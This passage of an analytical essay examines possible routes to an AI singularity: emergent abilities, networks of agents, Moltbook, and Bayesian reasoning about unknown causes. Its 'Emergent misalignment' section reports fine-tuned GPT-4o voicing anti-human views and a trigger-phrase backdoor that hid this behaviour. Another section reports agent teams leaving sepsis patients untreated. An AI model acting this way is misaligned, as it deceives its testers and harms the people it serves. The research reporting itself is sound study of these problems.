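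Other researchers soon found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large exams with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer. Performance still began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, whatever the scoring method.

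Another objection to calling the jumps a mirage is that people who want to use an ability, or who fear its misuse, often care whether the whole answer is right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and so is a computer program with one fatal error. Schaeffer and colleagues did show, though, that a better measure can sometimes give advance warning.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed individual training runs of small models in five sizes, with ten copies of each size that differed in their random starting values. On a simple repetition task, some copies of the smaller models never succeeded, and the others began to succeed at unpredictable points in training. Larger models learned earlier on average, and every copy in the two largest sizes succeeded. The probability of the right answer, which is a continuous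 measure, also jumped. Each jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to, and copying those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump recovered most of the improvement.

These results partly reconcile the two sides. If three copies out of ten acquire an ability at one size, six at the next and nine at the next, the average rises smoothly even though each copy either has the ability or lacks it. A developer who trains only one very large model can't be sure from the average whether that model will have the ability.

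Even an abrupt jump may be predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting values and watched for an internal circuit that usually forms before the ability to continue a repeated sequence. The circuit formed a median of 975 training steps before the ability appeared, about 15 percent of the run. Forecast intervals 300 steps wide contained the moment the ability appeared in all 15 runs that Howe held back for testing.

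The method can give false alarms. Howe built an artificial language in which the circuit was useful for something else, then trained ten models that could not acquire the ability, and the warning went off in all ten. Adding a second signal fixed this, but only because Howe knew which ability to expect and how it works. No one has shown that such forecasts work on the largest models, and people can use them to predict when an ability will arrive, but not which abilities are on the way. Wei and colleagues thought it likely that nobody knew the full range of tasks their models could already do.

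### Emergent misalignment

A clearer example of something nobody predicted came from giving an existing model extra training, without making it larger. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises whose answers contained undisclosed security holes that the user had not asked for. The exercises had nothing to do with ethics or with AI's attitude to people. Afterwards, about 20 percent of the model's answers to a selected set of ordinary questions were malicious or anti-human, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions. The retrained model gave them considerably less often on a broader set of questions.

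Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same faulty code when the user requested it for a computer security class. So the effect depended on the apparent intent behind the code as well as its faults. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. It then gave the malicious answers mainly when that phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase could easily have missed the problem.

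Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they showed AI safety researchers a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. The survey was informal, but it is better evidence of surprise than the usual claim, made afterwards, that nobody saw a result coming. The argument about scoring does not apply here, because the experiment compares two versions of one model on the same questions.

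### Patchwork AGI

If one model can surprise its developers, a network of models from different companies leaves even more room for surprise. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the first AGI might be such a network. The idea is close to the collective pathway in DeepMind's later list of four pathways, but the focus is on how general ability could arise without anyone intending it.

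The argument starts from the uneven skills of today's AI agents, which can do advanced science and still make trivial mistakes. A single top model is also too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and developers supply many of them. Shared communication standards then let agents find one another and pass on work. For a financial report, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trends and a fourth combine the results, although none could write the report alone. As more specialists join, the network can do more kinds of task, and eventually it might do anything that people routinely do, while each agent remains well below that level.

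This could happen unnoticed because developers test agents one at a time, and every agent would pass as narrow. The network might gain skills slowly, or its abilities might increase suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the program that divides up the work, with no change to any other agent. Tomašev and colleagues think it could also happen without a central orchestrator, if agents bought skills from one another. People might be part of the network too, doing narrow jobs it assigned toward goals it set.

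To recognise a patchwork AGI, they would look for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete, and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They would also map which agents communicate, and watch for stable, heavily used clusters that work as "intelligence cores". Since there may be no clear moment of arrival, they recommend following trends as well as setting thresholds. The proposed signs are of little use until someone can see traffic between agents that belong to different companies.

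One of their premises has weakened. They cite a limit of under three hours on the software tasks most models could complete, but single agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As each agent becomes more general, there is less need for a network to combine the skills of many.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the idea of one enormous mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new ways of combining minds. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, "growing like a city".

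Their main evidence about AI comes from inside single models. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, its written reasoning starts to resemble a debate between several viewpoints, though nobody trained it to do that. Strengthening the debate improves its accuracy on hard problems. This is a good example of emergence, but it gives limited support to the larger claim because the voices share one model and one record of the conversation, whereas separate agents have to exchange messages and may have different goals.

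In *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Kilov doubts that general intelligence requires anything emergent. He is replying to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. In their view, real intelligence does "more with less" by carrying a few deep ideas from one field to another, and a huge collection of specialised calculators would not qualify. Kilov answers that people rarely meet this standard. In one experiment, volunteers read about a general who splits his army to attack a fortress from several directions, and then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation. Without a hint, only 3 out of 15 thought of using several weak rays at once. Expert radiologists' skill at searching medical images also doesn't make them better than other people at finding Waldo in a picture book.

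Kilov concludes that AGI might be an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised modules with no unifying principle. If he is right, general ability could build up simply as more modules are added, and anyone looking for qualitatively new collective abilities might find nothing remarkable at any stage.

### What teams of agents have done in experiments

So far, groups of agents have often done worse than a single agent. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, from Apple, found that self-organising teams tended to average the views of experts and non-experts when they should have relied on the experts, and larger teams did this more. This is evidence against the idea that a patchwork will easily assemble itself. Two larger studies from 2026 examined why groups fail.

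In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave a single agent and a team of nine agents the same task: write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The 100 test cases included 28 patients with sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both targets and had to prioritize either saving lives or saving money.

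The teams let many more patients go untreated than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and at most about 5 for the two weakest. Stronger models had larger gaps on this task, but not on a second one, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted these results from tests of a single agent, or even from the team's results on the other task.

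Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after its own part, so the teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice the missed cases and fix them. When the researchers controlled statistically for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation was weaker for the recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety document for the whole team.

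Psychologists have known about diffusion of responsibility since 1968, when John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people are less likely to help in an emergency if they think others are present. A social psychologist might have predicted the sepsis result, or at least suggested the test, so the result is closer to an unknown known than to something nobody could have imagined.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each working for a different person and sharing a scarce resource, with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, a team that could exchange messages achieved 30 percent, and a team that could not achieved 7 percent. In larger teams, a smaller share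 of agents ever acted. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, that share fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

Communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic, teams using four of the five models did as well or better when their agents could not message each other, partly because all the agents could read shared patient notes. When agents placed group orders, they almost always sent one user's special request to the agent that would complete the order, but that agent had often acted before the message arrived. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made little difference. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 orders, while simply rerunning them fixed 46 percent. In the computing-budget setting, by contrast, having a team leader helped at every team size. Because the causes of failure differed between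 settings, a list of the failures in three of them would not have been a reliable guide to the fourth.

Neither study directly tests patchwork AGI, because a single agent could do every task in them, and the hypothesis is about work that no single agent can do. Paliskara and colleagues mention one success of that general sort, in which a large number of agents together produced OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. But that was a deliberate project by one company, with a common goal, and patchwork AGI is supposed to need neither.

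### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. It is the nearest thing to a public trial of whether agents organise themselves spontaneously. Within three days more than 150,000 agents had registered, and some appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

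People did much of this. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers traced the site's claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that a flaw let anyone post as any agent. Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted by themselves. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, and repeated prompting by a person should make them uneven. Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3.

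Of the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times in the first two weeks, Li classed 15 percent as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 55 percent as human-influenced (scores above 1). Of six themes that had spread widely in the press, three, including the consciousness claims and Crustafarianism, began with irregular accounts, and none began with a clearly autonomous one. Four accounts, probably under common control, wrote about a third of all comments.

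The percentages are rough, since a crash or a change of settings could also make an agent post irregularly. Li checks the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown of the site, but the paper's two accounts of what happened next conflict. In one, the human-influenced agents returned first, and in the other, the autonomous agents resumed before their owners got involved. The evidence from the security flaw does not depend on this method, and it is reason enough not to take the early posts at face value.

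Moltbook also did not grow in the way a singularity requires. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compares Moltbook's 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments up to the end of July with six months of early Reddit. Activity on Moltbook peaked in the second week. Comments then levelled off and posts kept falling, while Reddit grew throughout. Tens of thousands of agents were active for less than two weeks, and only hundreds stayed active for three months or more.

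The agents did not form much of a society either. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 percent in typical human networks. Di Ciocco and colleagues found the same one-way pattern over the longer period, and the content of Moltbook's communities matched their names less and less over time. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether this was a thin imitation of human behaviour or a different kind of social behaviour.

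Moltbook was not close to a patchwork AGI by the signs that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Its agents rarely answered each other and soon disappeared, so they did not form stable, busy clusters. But Moltbook gave them little reason to cooperate, because they were there to post, not to finish a job. Agents that buy and sell useful work would be a better test, but their traffic would mostly run through private systems, where outside researchers could not collect it as they did Moltbook's.

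## The argument that an unknown route exists, and the objections to it

Known parts can behave in ways nobody predicted, as the retrained GPT-4o and the teams of agents did. It is a bigger claim that a singularity could come from a cause no one has described at all. The case for that claim has four premises:

1. The definition of a singularity mentions only effects, so different causes could produce one.
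2. Past lists of possible causes were incomplete.
3. Nothing known rules out further causes. So an unknown route is possible.
4. What is possible in this sense deserves more than a negligible credence.

An unknown route is "possible" here only in the weak sense that nothing anyone knows rules it out, and there may still turn out to be no such route. In the same sense, a thief facing a four-digit lock can say that any of the 10,000 codes might open it, although only one will. Premise 3 would establish this weak possibility by itself. The record of incomplete lists matters more for the step to probability in premise 4, because it is some evidence of how often people miss real causes.

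### A definition that names no cause

The three-part definition that Thorstad uses leaves the cause of a singularity open, just as the word "burn" doesn't specify what caused the burn. Some writers include the cause in the definition, as the word "sunburn" does. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "singularity" only for an explosion through Good's mechanism. Under that definition, a break with some other cause would still be a break, but it would need another name.

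Chalmers also gives a good reason to think that several causes could have this effect, because his argument for an explosion works without any notion of intelligence. It needs a capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of G can create systems with proportionally more of it. It also needs a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability, for example, and H some kind of reasoning. If each generation of systems has at least δ times as much G as the one before, then after n generations

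G ≥ G0 × δ^n

where G0 is the starting level. If δ is 1.1, G has grown a hundredfold after 49 generations and a thousandfold after 73.

Since G can be any capacity, the argument leaves room for ones that nobody has considered. But it is easy to invent a loop that sounds plausible and doesn't work in practice. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers recounts a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences suggested. A superteacher could teach even better teachers, who could teach better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". People have taught teachers for thousands of years without one. Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain may cause diminishing returns.

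The loop also has to be fast. The economist Robin Hanson objected that human intelligence is rising anyway, through cultural development and the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this comes to only 90 points in 300 years, whereas he was thinking of a gap like the one between people and mice, opening within centuries.

### Causes that scientists missed

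The main philosophical support for premise 2 comes from Kyle Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Votsis's review of the book explains that the evidence of the day confirmed these alternatives about as well as the theories scientists held. Brigandt (2007) adds an induction from the history of science, that if scientists repeatedly missed such alternatives in the past, they are probably missing some now.

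One of Stanford's cases is Darwin's theory of heredity, which proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive cells. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. This sort of blind spot is most harmful when people reason by elimination, because ruling out every explanation but one doesn't show that the remaining one is true if the correct explanation was never considered.

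Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, regards Stanford's problem as a new combination of two old ones: the same evidence can fit several theories, and many theories once thought true were later rejected. He thinks people can cope with both by believing only the best-supported parts of a theory. Similarly, the growth equation for singularities may survive even if the list of loops changes a great deal, because a newly discovered route would still need feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate.

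A more serious difficulty is that Stanford's cases concern effects that are known to exist. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated how much longer the Sun could shine, but made an exception for energy sources then unknown. He was right to, since the Sun runs on nuclear fusion. But people could see the Sun shining, so it had to have some source of energy. No one has observed a singularity, so there may be no unknown cause to find.

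### Rutherford and Szilard

The nuclear chain reaction is a closer parallel, because physicists failed to foresee the cause of something that had not yet happened. In September 1933 *The Times* reported a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day. As Hargittai tells the story in *Leo Szilard*, Rutherford said that anyone looking for power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was thinking about the report while waiting at a traffic light in London when the idea of a chain reaction came to him.

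The story may have become neater over the years. According to the BBC's *A Point of View*, Szilard told two versions of it, and the idea may have come in October. His patent application is better documented. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates it to 12 March 1934 and describes his main advance on earlier work as the use of neutrons and chain reactions instead of protons.

Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind, but he spoke as if there were no others. An experimenter who fires protons at atoms misses nearly all of them, and each hit needs a new proton from the machine, so the process uses more energy than it releases. In the terms of the growth equation, it has no loop. Szilard thought of a reaction that would have one. If an atom that absorbs one neutron gives off two, those two can set off two more atoms, then four, then eight. By the eightieth doubling, the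 reaction involves about half a kilogram of uranium.

Even so, Szilard had named a route without knowing of an element that would behave this way. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, notes that Szilard's idea came five years before the discovery of fission, nine before the first self-sustaining reaction and twelve before the atomic bomb fell on Japan. H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, long before anyone knew the mechanism. A careful list of known ways to release atomic energy, written in August 1933, would have missed the one that worked, although a reader of Wells could already have worried about the bomb.

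### Feared mechanisms that proved empty

Szilard's idea is famous because it worked, but similar loops that people feared came to nothing. In the 1960s some chemists thought they had found a new kind of water, called polywater. A 1969 letter to the journal *Nature* warned that a small amount might convert ordinary water into more of itself and spread through the oceans. Polywater turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Some people also feared that a particle collider would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which would convert the nuclei around it and keep growing. Colliders have smashed heavy nuclei together for a quarter of a century without producing one.

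Anyone who heard the three ideas early on would have had trouble picking out the real one. This weakens premise 2 as evidence for an unknown route. New entries on a list show that people had missed some descriptions, but the argument depends on people having missed causes that work. A fair estimate of how often people miss such causes would count ideas that failed, such as polywater, as well as ideas that worked, such as the chain reaction. It would also count the lists that turned out to be complete, which historians have little reason to write about.

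### Whether the lists of routes have grown

Published lists of routes to a singularity grew from one entry in 1965 to four in 1993, and they have changed several times since. How much of this growth is real depends on how finely one divides the entries. Good's 1965 list was already complete if "something improves whatever improves it" counts as a single route, but if every new training method counts as a route, no list will ever be complete, and premise 2 is true but trivial. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* similarly objects that Stanford never defines which unconceived alternatives are relevant.

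A practical test of a new route is whether someone watching for the routes already listed would have missed it. Most of the routes Vinge added in 1993 pass, because someone who followed only computer laboratories could have overlooked biological improvement of the brain, or a person and a computer merging into one superhuman mind.

The later additions are weaker examples of new routes. Groups of AI agents that are collectively superintelligent resemble Vinge's networks that "wake up", but with fewer people in them. Forethought's software loop is a more precise version of Good's idea. Its loop through robot-built chip factories is more plausibly new, since it could accelerate in places where nobody was looking for AI research. Google DeepMind's list includes a "paradigm shift" but describes no mechanism for it, so it cannot count as a discovered route.

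Chalmers's 2010 list of possible paths to human-level AI is a useful check because we can now compare it with what happened next. The list included direct programming, brain emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning, and he added, "Perhaps there are others still." He doubted that direct programming would succeed. Machine learning, which produced today's leading systems, was on his list, though he did not say what kind of learning would work.

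By this test, the list grew considerably between 1965 and 1993 but has gained perhaps one entry in the three decades since. Either it is nearly complete, or the people who write such lists have read one another and look in the same places. The lists alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Premise 2 therefore has good support from the history of science but rather little from the recent history of this subject.

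### Reasons to expect growth to slow

Premise 3 is that nothing known rules out further causes. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that the intelligence of AI systems will keep accelerating, and several of them also apply to other kinds of growth.

| Reason for doubt | Thorstad's evidence or illustration | Routes it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | Advocates expect machines to surpass people by as much as people surpass mice | All |
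| Good ideas become harder to find | New US drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to under 1 in the 2000s | All that depend on repeated discovery |
| Bottlenecks | Speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm makes it at most ten times faster | All that have a step that cannot speed up |
| Physical limits | The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom | All, at different points |
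| Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power | Exponential growth in computing brought at best linear gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting | AI driven by computing power |

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He argues that using AI researchers will not remove this difficulty, because it lies in the problems that remain. For example, the density of transistors on computer chips doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry kept adding researchers and money. The progress from a given amount of research fell eighteenfold over that period.

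The objection about diminishing returns to research applies to every route that needs a new idea in each round, but some feedback loops grow by copying. A chain reaction, for example, can keep doubling without any new discovery. A route of this kind, perhaps one based on machines that build more of themselves, would avoid the problem of diminishing returns to research and continue until something else limited it.

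A bottleneck would probably be that obstacle. If a fraction f of a process becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If the steps that can be sped up take 90% of a process's time, making them ten times faster makes the whole process 5.3 times faster. Making them a hundred times faster makes it 9.2 times faster, and no improvement to those steps can make it more than 10 times faster. A route nobody has described would probably have slow steps too, but nobody can say what they would be or how long they would take.

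Physical limits apply to every route and guarantee that growth will end, but they prevent a break in history only if growth reaches them before the break occurs. A nuclear explosion also stops, but only after its fuel has blown apart.

The objection about computing power applies to the fewest routes. A person who finds it convincing should lower her credence only in routes that rely on more computing. The unknown routes' share of the remaining probability would then rise, as it did for the forecaster whose described routes lost half their probability. Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits lower the probability of nearly every route, including the unknown ones.

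These reasons reduce how much credence a singularity deserves, but none of them contradicts premise 3. Thorstad himself says that they do not make a singularity physically impossible, and that their role is to put the burden of proof on its advocates.

### Chalmers's defence and the evidence since

Chalmers expected the objection about diminishing returns and called it perhaps the most serious of its kind. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the gains never stop but total only about 21 percent. His argument for an explosion therefore relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, and suggests that a fairly small difference in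 ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing important.

Thorstad replies that the example comes from a single moment very early in computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that the thesis holds through many rounds. He also objects that intelligence is not the same as the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

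Recent work has weakened the second reply. Genewein and colleagues cite AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in AI, and improved the circuits of chips in production. Another case is the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. People can now look at AI systems' designs instead of inferring from the systems' general intelligence that they can do design work.

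The evidence on diminishing returns is more mixed. Thorstad cited forecasters who thought the regular doubling of chip density would end in this decade or had already ended. But progress no longer depends on chips alone, because algorithms have also been improving quickly, mostly through many small changes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

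This makes an early halt less likely. But steady progress can hide falling productivity, as it did with chips, and companies have been spending far more on AI hardware each year. The figures would be stronger evidence against Thorstad if they showed steady progress while research effort stayed the same.

Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that no one had. An obvious candidate now is the length of the tasks AI can complete. Lewis's *General capability* compares a popular chart of this measure, which rises exponentially or faster, with another popular chart, an index of test results that rises in roughly a straight line. Lewis doubts that either chart measures an underlying quantity called capability in the way a thermometer measures temperature. Task length is therefore a weaker answer to Thorstad's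 challenge than it seems, and the straight lines he relied on are also weaker evidence than they seem.

His point about sampling a single moment has held up better. The recent evidence covers a longer stretch of the curve than Turing's example did, but that stretch is still short compared with the growth an explosion would require. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument. He falls back partly on speed, arguing that a machine no cleverer than people might do in a second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in five years.

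Most of this evidence is about the best-known route, and it says little about the chance of an unknown one.

### From possible to probable

Premise 4 requires a more than negligible credence, and Thorstad thinks arguments like this one do not justify it. He writes that it is not enough to show that very fast growth is physically possible or that the evidence fails to exclude it. In the case of emergence, he accepts that abilities can appear suddenly and that one or more such leaps could in theory lead to superintelligence, but he wants an argument for giving this a more than negligible probability. He objects in the same way to Bostrom's suggestion that a single clever insight in software might produce superintelligence in one step. That suggestion is close to an unknown route, and Thorstad finds no evidence for it beyond the fact that it could happen.

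In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell recommends spreading credence over several models instead of relying on the best one. Suppose a person gives 90 percent credence to a model in which the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000, and 10 percent to a model in which it is one in ten. Her overall estimate is about 1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the model she thinks is probably wrong. For an estimate of one in 10,000, she would have to be about 99.9 percent sure that the second model is mistaken. Chappell's own estimate for a global existential catastrophe this century is around 1 percent, though he says such numbers are basically made up.

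In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell adds that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average, unless an opposite possibility cancels it. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that anyone can name more claims of this sort, such as that everyone will in future be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. If a hundred mutually exclusive claims each get 1 percent, their probabilities already add up to 100 percent, so most strong claims about the future must have very low probabilities. Repeating the gambit within one argument also makes the whole argument very unlikely to be right: with five doubtful steps, each given a 1 percent chance assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is one in ten billion.

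Chappell replies that his 1 percent was an illustration and that his point was about averaging over models. He allows people to give a claim an extremely low credence if they sincerely think it deserves one, and he does so himself with a stranger who promises astronomical rewards in return for money. But he does not accept that the burden of proof falls on whoever assigns the higher probability, because people start with different views of what is implausible and neither side can assume that its own are right. The two philosophers therefore disagree mainly about how much credence a claim should have before anyone argues for it, and hardly at all about arithmetic.

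Chappell goes further in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, where he sets out a minimal argument for worrying about AI safety. He writes that there is no barrier in principle to superintelligence and that it is "just a matter of time" until people develop it. That prediction is reasonable for a technology that large companies are spending heavily to build, but it does not apply to an unknown route, because nobody can be trying to build something that no one has described.

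An unknown route also covers every cause nobody has described, unlike the absurdly specific example of the Christmas carols, so small probabilities can add up. If 10,000 independent causes each had a one in a million chance of producing a singularity, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1 percent. But nobody knows how many such causes exist, if any.

Unknown causes can also make a singularity less likely. The population curve of 1960 failed because birth rates fell, which its equation did not allow for. Anyone who gives some probability to unknown routes should therefore give some to unknown obstacles, which could stop growth on any route. An unknown route would still have some chance of leading to a singularity, because an obstacle to one kind of growth need not affect another. But more ignorance does not always make a singularity more likely.

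Rutherford's mistake shows that experts can overlook a cause that matters, which is enough to support premise 4 if the premise only rules out a credence of zero. But if "more than negligible" means something like 1 percent, a few famous oversights cannot establish that figure without some idea of how many lists of possible causes were complete and how many feared mechanisms turned out not to be real.

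## Giving a probability to what nobody has thought of

A forecaster who accepts that an unknown route to a singularity deserves some probability will find it hard to fit that probability in with her others, because the standard rules of probability require a complete list of possibilities. She can add "something else" to her list, or she can take an argument about the known possibilities and estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Either way, she gets a definite answer only by supplying a number for which she has hardly any evidence.

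### Why Bayes' rule needs a complete list

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise credences in light of new evidence. You multiply your credence in each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Then you rescale the results so that they add up to one.

In an invented example, an index of AI progress suddenly starts rising faster, and an analyst considers two explanations. She assigns a probability of two-thirds to more computing power and one-third to better algorithms. Then she learns that a small laboratory that had bought no new chips and changed none of its methods showed the same jump. She thinks this had a 1 percent chance if the cause was computing power and a 2 percent chance if it was algorithms. Two-thirds of 1 percent equals one-third of 2 percent, so after rescaling she gives each explanation 50 percent. She is still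 certain that one of them is right, although the evidence had at most a 2 percent chance under either.

A sensible person would suspect a third explanation, but Bayes' rule cannot add one. A hypothesis missing from the list in effect has a credence of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero. Its credence therefore stays at zero however much evidence arrives, as Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) note in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*. In the basic model of learning in *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a person can be repeatedly surprised, and abandon one set of beliefs after another, without ever considering that her current set might be incomplete.

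One response is to list every reasonable hypothesis from the start. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes such a list. Each hypothesis has a starting credence of 2^(−K), where K is roughly the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it, so a hypothesis that needs 10 more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's credence. The list is meant to include any hypothesis someone might later think of, but nobody can write it out, and no general method can compute K. Sterkenburg and de Heide hold that, even in theory, a Bayesian cannot include every possible truth from the start.

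### The catch-all hypothesis

In 1970, the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed a more modest remedy, which was to reason about the seriously proposed hypotheses and add a catch-all hypothesis that none of them is true. The analyst's credences might then be 0.6 for computing power, 0.3 for algorithms and 0.1 for the catch-all. They add up to one, keep the 2-to-1 ratio between the two stated explanations, and leave room for an explanation she has missed.

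Both the idea and the main objection to it are older than Shimony's paper. *The “catch-all” factor* includes part of a discussion among statisticians, published in 1962, in which George Barnard said that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage answered that you can always complete the list with "something else". Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads, given the hypothesis "something else". Nobody can say, because "something else" covers pennies with two heads, pennies with two tails and many other possibilities.

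Without that likelihood, Bayes' rule cannot revise the catch-all. Let x be the probability of the small laboratory's jump if the true explanation is one the analyst has not thought of. Her revised credence in the catch-all is

0.1x / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1x)

If x is 0.001, this comes to just under 1 percent, and if x is 0.5, it comes to 81 percent. Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, the result could range from 0 to 89 percent. Her credences in the two stated explanations are indefinite too, because they have the same denominator. Only the ratio between those two is still definite, since x drops out of it.

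Savage conceded that this likelihood would be vague in practice, but he thought the method workable as long as a person could honestly tell herself that "something else" was rather improbable. Dennis Lindley instead said that the probability of a hypothesis is always conditional on there being nothing new, and that if somebody has a brilliant new idea tomorrow, we bring it in. He allowed the other hypotheses a probability of ε, the letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities. Barnard replied that ε might be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance."

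Lindley's answer works for comparing stated hypotheses with each other. But anyone asking about an unknown route wants to know ε itself, and Barnard was right that conditional probabilities don't determine it. Egon Pearson, who was also there, said it was tempting to start out knowing that the probabilities are conditional and then forget this on reaching the answer. Suppose a forecaster considers only the described routes and calculates that the software loop accounts for 70 percent of the chance of a singularity. She makes Pearson's mistake if she then says that any singularity has a 70 percent chance of coming from software.

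Defining the catch-all by what it would explain can make it less vague. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) does this for two families of theory in particle physics, supersymmetry and grand unification. For each piece of evidence that these theories could explain, the model adds the hypothesis that some other viable theory explains it. The catch-all then has at least a rough likelihood for that evidence, although its starting probability is still a judgement. A forecaster could do the same with the hypothesis that a feedback loop nobody has described is accelerating growth. She would know what the hypothesis predicted about growth, even if she didn't know what else it predicted.

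### Adding a new hypothesis

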